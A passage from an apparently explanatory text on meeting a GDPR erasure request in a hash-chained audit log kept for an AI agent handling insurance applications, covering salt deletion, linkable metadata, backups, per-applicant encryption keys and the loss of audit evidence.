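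To erase the applicant, the insurer has the vendor delete the database entry and the salt. The chain stays intact, so this part of the remedy works. Whether the deletion satisfies the GDPR depends on what else remains. The EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data. But once the salt is gone, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided nobody has leaked the salt or broken the algorithm.

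Other details can still identify her. If the chained record contained her application number and the billing system still listed it, anyone with access to both could link them. The exact time, 10:14:40, could match an entry in the mail server's log. The vendor also has to find copies in backups, in the auditor's files and at the company that hosts the model. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* (2026) summarises the basic test, which is that data is anonymous only if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person.

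Backups are easier to handle if the vendor encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key, because destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) suggests this method. The EDPB warns, however, that encrypted data is still personal data, and that someone may break today's encryption if the data survives long enough.

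Erasure also removes evidence from the audit trail. Afterwards, the vendor can still show that Agent B opened a document and sent an email on 1 June 2028, using version 3.2 of its instructions, but not what the letter said or why the price was €310. If the vendor kept the salt, the applicant could later produce her own copy of the letter and prove that Agent B had read it, but the hash would then still be linked to her. The insurer should therefore work out what it needs for error statistics before it erases anything. For example, it could add one to a monthly count of misread letters and keep that count after erasing her file.
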